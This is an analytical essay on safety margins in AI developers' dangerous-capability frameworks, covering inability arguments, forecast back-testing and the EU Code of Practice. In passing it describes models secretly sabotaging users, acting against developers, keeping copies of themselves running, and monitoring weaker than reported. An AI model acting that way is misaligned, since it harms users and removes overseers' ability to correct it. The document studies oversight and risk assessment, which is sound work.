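OpenAI's description of its earlier models also matters for gpt-oss, which it released three weeks later. The company defended that release partly by showing that a fine-tuned version was no more capable overall than o3. Most of the agent's results were comparisons with o3. If o3 was one of the models on the cusp, a model about as capable as o3 had very little margin.

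OpenAI trained the agent to refuse and added two layers of monitoring to all its traffic. The first layer caught 96% of biology-related content in a test, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. The company also banned users who tried to create biological threats. It took no such precautions for hacking, because the agent performed about as well as o3 and could not complete either of two simulated attacks without being given part of the solution.

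OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the approach to other developers as a best practice. Anthropic's policy obliged the company to act on its doubts, but OpenAI said it had "chosen" to do so, and a developer that acts early by choice can decide differently about its next model.

### Models that set off Google DeepMind's alerts

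Google DeepMind's alert thresholds flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next assessment, which leaves time to evaluate it further. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to The Decoder. The company had carried out a full safety review because the model differed so much from earlier ones. The Decoder took the alert to mean that the model could already give such help, which overstates the result because an alert comes before the critical level.

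ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached the alert threshold for hacking, so the company tested the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thoroughly in that field. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and mitigations stayed active for both weapons and hacking. The company released both models. This fits the general practice described by Google DeepMind (2025) of applying mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

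Two alerts without a critical result don't show that the alert threshold was too low, because a safety margin is supposed to produce such alerts. But an alert doesn't show whether a model is slightly past the alert threshold or has reached the critical level. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google had to settle that question with further tests and judgement. Its position was then similar to Anthropic's with Opus 4, except that Google concluded its model was below the critical level, while Anthropic left the question open.

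### Why arguments from inability wear out

A developer that relies on any of these tests is arguing that its model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an *inability argument*, and set out what it has to establish:

- A team of testers has identified the ways in which people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe.
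- The test tasks are such that a model that can't do them can't carry out any of those plans.
- The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability that the tasks need.
- The model will still fail after anything it learns, or anyone adds to it, while it is in use.
- The testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people and models they worry about.

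The argument fails if any of these six claims is false. If a developer is 95% sure of each and the claims are independent, it can be only 74% (0.95⁶) sure of them all. If it is 99.5% sure of each, it can be 97% sure of them all.

A large margin makes such high confidence possible. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is so limited that it would be very unlikely to be dangerous even if its evaluators had overlooked a prompt, a threat or a better scaffold. A model just below the threshold could be dangerous if they had overlooked any one of these. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong evidence, but say that a developer must demonstrate a large margin because later scaffolds can add capability. They suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task.

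They also rate the arguments as weak in *scalability*, meaning that these arguments will not work for very capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that dangerous-capability tests are meant to detect, such as making enough money to keep copies of itself running. Better tests could not fix the argument at that point, because its conclusion would be false.

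If a developer cannot show a margin and so acts as though the model has crossed the threshold, it has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm (a *control argument*) or that the model would not cause harm even though it could (a *trustworthiness argument*). With Opus 4, Anthropic stopped relying on what the model couldn't do and began relying on its classifiers and security. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards were adequate, it had to restrict the model and stop scaling up.

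### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

The rule was harder to apply to AI research. The lower of Anthropic's two research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. The company added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

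Anthropic supplemented those assessments with a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, which covered the danger of the model secretly working against its users. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

This met much of what crossing the threshold would have required. For the lower threshold, the policy called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced for Opus 4. It also called for a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. A sabotage report contains much of the same information as this written case.

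Treating Opus 4.6 as having crossed the lower threshold would still have had consequences, because Anthropic would then have had to show that the model was far enough below the higher research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It could no longer use its old checkpoint of two- to eight-hour programming tasks to show this. If it had no other way to do so, it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights. A developer that cannot show a margin below one threshold may therefore have to show one below the next, until it reaches a level for which it has no safeguards.

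Whether Anthropic kept to its rule is debatable. The rule applied when staff were "unable to make the required showing", and the company held that they had made it, though less objectively than before. On a stricter reading, a case that rests increasingly on subjective judgement is no longer strong evidence, so the company should have treated the model as having crossed the threshold. Both readings are possible because the policy did not define how strong the case had to be. The sabotage report reduced the practical downside of the looser reading.

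Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole framework. The version in force since July 2026 has no rule requiring Anthropic to act as if a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe once it reaches a threshold, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It does commit to publishing its reasoning in risk reports. For models that might act against their developers, it accepts that the safety argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and expects to need monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

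### The judgements of late 2026

METR examined one such argument in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

So the conclusion still depended mainly on an inability argument, the kind that Clymer and colleagues expect to fail as models improve. The alternatives were not ready to replace it. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

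A best guess that the risk is low is useful, but it doesn't show that the models are far below a threshold. Under the 2025 rule, a developer with only that evidence would have had to act as though its models had crossed the threshold. The finding was also about the models of July, and by early November Anthropic thought it might soon meet its threshold for automated research.

By November 2026, Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known types of biological weapon. That month, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if a team with millions of dollars and well-trained recent graduates could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have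 to recruit.

Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The doubt is reasonable, because the test has to stand in for work that hardly anyone can do and that nobody can safely try out. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 against an earlier version of this threshold in 2025, it used questions about creative biology, but had no clear pass mark for them and believed that models had already overtaken human experts. It declined to treat the results as strong evidence either way. On AISI's hardest cyber range, a capability has since gone from absent to reliable between one model and the next. If that happened in biology, an accurate finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold would be weak evidence that its successor was too.

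Acting early on this threshold would be less of a burden for Anthropic than the word "threshold" suggests. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It could extend its classifiers to those uses before it was sure a model had crossed. The recommendation for the whole industry is much more demanding, since it would probably include security against well-resourced attackers trying to steal the weights.

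### What it costs to act early

Safeguards have drawbacks even when a model turns out not to need them. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and they use extra computation, though Anthropic called the amount moderate. Anthropic also expected 5–10% of its staff to work on ASL-3 security. Scientists who need answers about dangerous organisms have to apply for exemptions. But the developer can practise using its safeguards before it depends on them, and it can switch them off later.

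Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability or will gain it before the next test, *H* the harm to expect if it does and the developer has done nothing, *e* the share of that harm that the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*)

Suppose the expected harm is $10 billion. If filters cost $20 million and prevent 80% of the harm, the developer should add them whenever *p* is above 0.25%. If the only available response is a halt that costs $5 billion and prevents all the harm, *p* has to be above 50% to justify it. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that works well for filters is difficult to follow when the next step is a halt.

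Other developers' choices also affect *e*. Google DeepMind argues that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic no longer promises to meet an absolute standard of safety unilaterally, for a similar reason. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. If rival models could do the same damage, a response by one company might prevent only 10% of the harm. In that case, the filters would still be worthwhile if *p* were above 2%, but the halt would not be justified at any probability.

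This is a serious objection to halting unilaterally, but a poor reason to drop the default rule for less burdensome measures. The objection also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer reasons the same way. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this by making some commitments conditional on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

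The default rule was easiest to follow in biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI had built filters before they were sure they needed them. In AI research, the next safeguard was security against attacks by states, which takes far longer to build, and the evidence became subjective before Anthropic had that security in place. A developer should therefore decide how it will respond, and have that response ready, before it becomes unable to show a margin.

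## Checking and revising a margin

A safety margin depends on estimates of measurement error and under-elicitation, and every new model provides evidence about those estimates. A developer should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to widen or narrow the margin, and should record how often its estimates turn out to be wrong.

### When to change a margin

Anthropic's 2023 framework had separate procedures for tests that proved too cautious and tests that had missed something. In the first case, a model triggered a test, but staff found that the test left more than the intended sixfold buffer. Staff could then replace the test if they had confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk. Training could resume only after Anthropic had updated the framework. The board of directors had to approve the update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body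 that helps choose the board.

If staff found that a model already in use could pass a test it had failed earlier, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. If they did, the company would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers, investigate what had gone wrong and change its policy.

That policy change depended on an emergency, which seems too narrow a trigger. Testers can badly under-elicit a model without causing an emergency, because the buffer absorbs the error. The same methods have probably missed as much in other models, though. Suppose a developer with the 59-fold margin from the worked example allowed for a twofold shortfall in elicitation, then found a fourfold one in a deployed model. If fourfold proves typical, the margin has to double to 118-fold, and the action threshold on the example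 test falls from 20 to 16, even if nobody has misused the model.

Google DeepMind may adjust an alert threshold if progress is too fast for the buffer, which is a reason to lower it, or if a flagged model is found to be still far from the critical level, which is a reason to raise it. Both adjustments are optional, and the company doesn't specify a rate of progress that would require it to act.

A more predictable rule is to change the margin when one of its inputs changes:

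| New evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than the developer forecast | Widen the margin or test more often |
| Testers find more ability in an old model than before | Increase the allowance for weak elicitation |
| The developer plans to release weights that it used to keep private | Increase the allowance for later enhancements |
| Better data narrow the range of a past error | Reduce the uncertainty around that error |
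| Experts change their view of where danger begins | Move the capability of concern, and the action threshold with it |

The last row can favour a developer. Anthropic's 2023 framework allowed a model's safety level to fall if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available from non-AI sources.

### Moving the line to fit the model

A developer has the strongest incentive to find that a test is too cautious when a model has just triggered it. The finding may be correct, but if staff re-examine only the tests that models trigger, they will correct errors that make tests too strict and miss errors that make them too lenient. Repeated reviews also raise the chance of a wrong clearance. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is close to the capability of concern, the chance of at least one wrong clearance in five independent reviews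 is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

One remedy is to give the same scrutiny to some of the tests that the model failed. Another is to keep the old line for the model that prompted the review and apply the new one from the next assessment onwards. An exception is reasonable when the test was broken, for instance because its answers had leaked into the training data. Staff can also check the proposed line against earlier models. If a model scored below that line but later turned out to be much more capable than its score indicated, the line is too high.

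Developers can set rules in advance even for extreme cases. Anthropic said in 2023 that it might loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Published reasons help outsiders judge a change. SaferAI, an AI risk management group, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. Its report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, concludes that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding without a log of changes. It also describes a California law, SB 53, under which a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law makes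 it riskier to ignore a published line, but it could also encourage developers to write vague lines, which are harder to violate.

A developer can also change the testing instead of the threshold. If staff stop elicitation once a model's score nears 40, the published threshold is still 40, but models need more ability to reach it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that decisions about when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation shape a model's safety profile, yet developers don't have to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a margin, the most useful disclosure would be a stopping rule written before the first result, such as a fixed number of weeks or a minimum gain per week.

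The people in a company who want to release a model should not be the ones who approve a new line for it. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for this. A developer could let the risk owner propose a new line and require those responsible for assurance to check the evidence. Few companies had described such checks by the end of 2025. In SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies, seven scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

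Outside reviewers are harder to pressure, but they need access to more than the public documents, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed.

### Back-testing the estimates

To *back-test* a method is to compare its past forecasts with what happened. At each assessment, the developer records the score that it is 90% sure the next model will not exceed. If the method is sound, about one result in ten will exceed its bound. The chance that *k* or more out of *n* independent results will do so is

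P(*k* or more) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* results out of *n*. If four results out of ten exceed their bounds, the formula gives about 1.3%, so the developer should conclude that its bounds are too low.

But waiting for four would be a mistake. The table compares a sound method with one whose bounds fail 30% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

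| Bounds exceeded, out of 10 | Chance with a sound method | Chance with a 30% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 85% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 62% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 35% |

A developer that waits for four failures before acting will miss the bad method about two times in three. Acting after three failures is a better compromise, since a false alarm only makes the margin wider than necessary until more results come in.

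Ten assessments take two and a half years if done every three months, and five years if done every six. To learn sooner whether its method is sound, the developer can also record a median forecast, which results should exceed half the time. Under a sound method, there is only a 3% chance (1/32) that the first five results will all be above the median. Adding more tests to each assessment helps less than one might expect, because one unexpectedly strong model can exceed the bounds on all of them at once.

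The sizes of the misses show how far to move the margin. Suppose a developer expected fourfold growth in effective compute before each test, and the actual figures were 4, 5, 6 and 8. The typical growth is their geometric mean, (4 × 5 × 6 × 8)^(1/4), or about 5.6. Replacing 4 with 5.6 in the worked example raises the margin from 59 to 82. Four results are too few to estimate the uncertainty around that figure well, so the developer should not narrow the assumed uncertainty yet.

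Results from new models test the forecast of growth but reveal little about weak elicitation or later enhancements. To check the allowance for those, the developer can record an upper bound on what the *current* model will score when retested in a year. Testers should then retest it twice, first with only the methods available at the first assessment, applied with more effort, and then with newer methods as well. The gain in the first retest shows how much the original test missed, and any further gain in the second shows how much the new methods have added.

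Poor record-keeping can make the results look better than they are. For example, a developer may drop a forecast because models saturated the test before the next assessment, which would remove the cases in which progress was fastest. It should instead count a saturated test as a failed bound unless other evidence shows otherwise. It also has to keep running the old version of a test long enough to score forecasts made on it. Finally, it needs a stated margin to check, which Anthropic admitted in October 2024 it had lacked in one domain.

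Some of the necessary forecasts may already exist. In 2023 Anthropic promised to produce internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board and were not commitments. If the company kept them, it could now compare several years of forecasts with the models it built.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

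Until developers publish their own records, the accuracy of public forecasts is the best available guide. Todd scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

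Todd's own forecasts predicted faster progress than most, but were still too low on the hardest tests. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The difference in log-odds is 3.5, more than four times the width of a margin from 40% to 60%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year earlier.

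Of five formal forecasts, three were within Todd's stated range or on course to be, and the other two underestimated progress. If each range left a 10% chance of a higher result, two or more such misses in five would happen by chance about 8% of the time. That alone is weak evidence of a faulty method, particularly since the forecasts all depended on the same underlying progress. Many different groups also underestimated progress, which is more telling. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

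Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd was also thinking in percentage points, and did not realize that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds). After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

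Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in one survey were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd notes that forecasters were also right to expect little effect from AI on GDP and employment by now.

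One year of accurate forecasts proves little. A developer that back-tested its FrontierMath forecasts at the end of 2025 could have found them accurate, but scores more than doubled in the next nine months. Among the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, forecasters were furthest off on the one closest to a dangerous capability. When forecasts keep erring in the same direction, a developer should shift its forecast by the full expected error, instead of only widening the uncertainty around it.

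### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes a safety margin part of how a developer shows that it complies with the law. The chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. For each such risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

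The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties of" three things:

| The Code's wording | The Code's examples |
|---|---|
| "systemic risk sources" | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" |
| "systemic risk assessments" | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" |
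| "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations" | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |

The reference to historical accuracy is in effect a call for back-testing, because a developer can take its past errors into account only if it has recorded them.

Suppose a developer estimates that its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, but its evidence is also consistent with 80%. To allow for failing safeguards, it should judge the risk as though 20% of dangerous requests get through, four times its central estimate of 5%. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

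The Code does not set the margin's size or explain how to combine the uncertainties. Its wording also concerns the model under assessment, not an untested successor. Signatories cover successors separately by running lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set amount of training computation. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. If they gave these estimates as probability distributions, which the Code permits, the EU's AI Office could back-test them.

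Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, including "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Whenever it updates its framework, it must record how and why, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. The framework has to be final two weeks before a model's release. This deadline creates a dated record, but it won't prevent a developer from changing a threshold to fit its test results, because it may already have most of them by then.

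Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which matters only for developers of the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

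Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they must demonstrate compliance by other means, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses those alternatives. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, although following it is not conclusive proof that they comply with the Act.

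The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

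These powers let the Office question a margin, but it still depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and their supporters point out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Until the Office asks for margins in a common unit, it will have trouble telling whether one company's "appropriate" margin is ten times another's.

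### How developers' frameworks scored

SaferAI's assessment shows that developers had committed to little in writing by December 2025. SaferAI rated the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better commitments were feasible.

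One criterion concerned improvements made to a model after training. Google DeepMind, which had not said explicitly that its "safety buffer" was for such improvements, scored 25%. A low score is fair on that point, because outsiders can't check whether a buffer is large enough if they don't know what it is meant to cover.

SaferAI found a more basic weakness in how companies define the risk they are willing to accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company hasn't defined acceptable risk, nobody can derive the capability of concern from it or set a margin below that capability.

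Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors' models. Google DeepMind still does this in part. Under its April 2026 framework, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. SaferAI warns that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They would also miss a careful margin that a developer never published. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since, so the scores are better evidence of common gaps than of how those two companies compare today.

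### Questions to ask about a published margin

A reader who wants to judge a developer's margin can start with these questions:

1. What capability is the margin meant to keep models below, and how did the developer decide that danger begins there?
2. How large is the margin, in a unit that an outsider can convert into a test score?
3. Does it allow for weak elicitation, later enhancements, growth before the next test and the time needed to build safeguards?
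4. Which attackers does it assume, and would it still hold if someone stole or released the weights?
5. What evidence supports each allowance, and how old are the models that the evidence comes from?
6. How much larger would the margin be if all the errors were at their worst together?
7. How often have results exceeded the developer's past bounds, and by how much?
8. What must the developer do when a model reaches the action threshold, and is that response ready?
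9. Who can move the threshold after seeing a result, and who outside the company can check the reasons?
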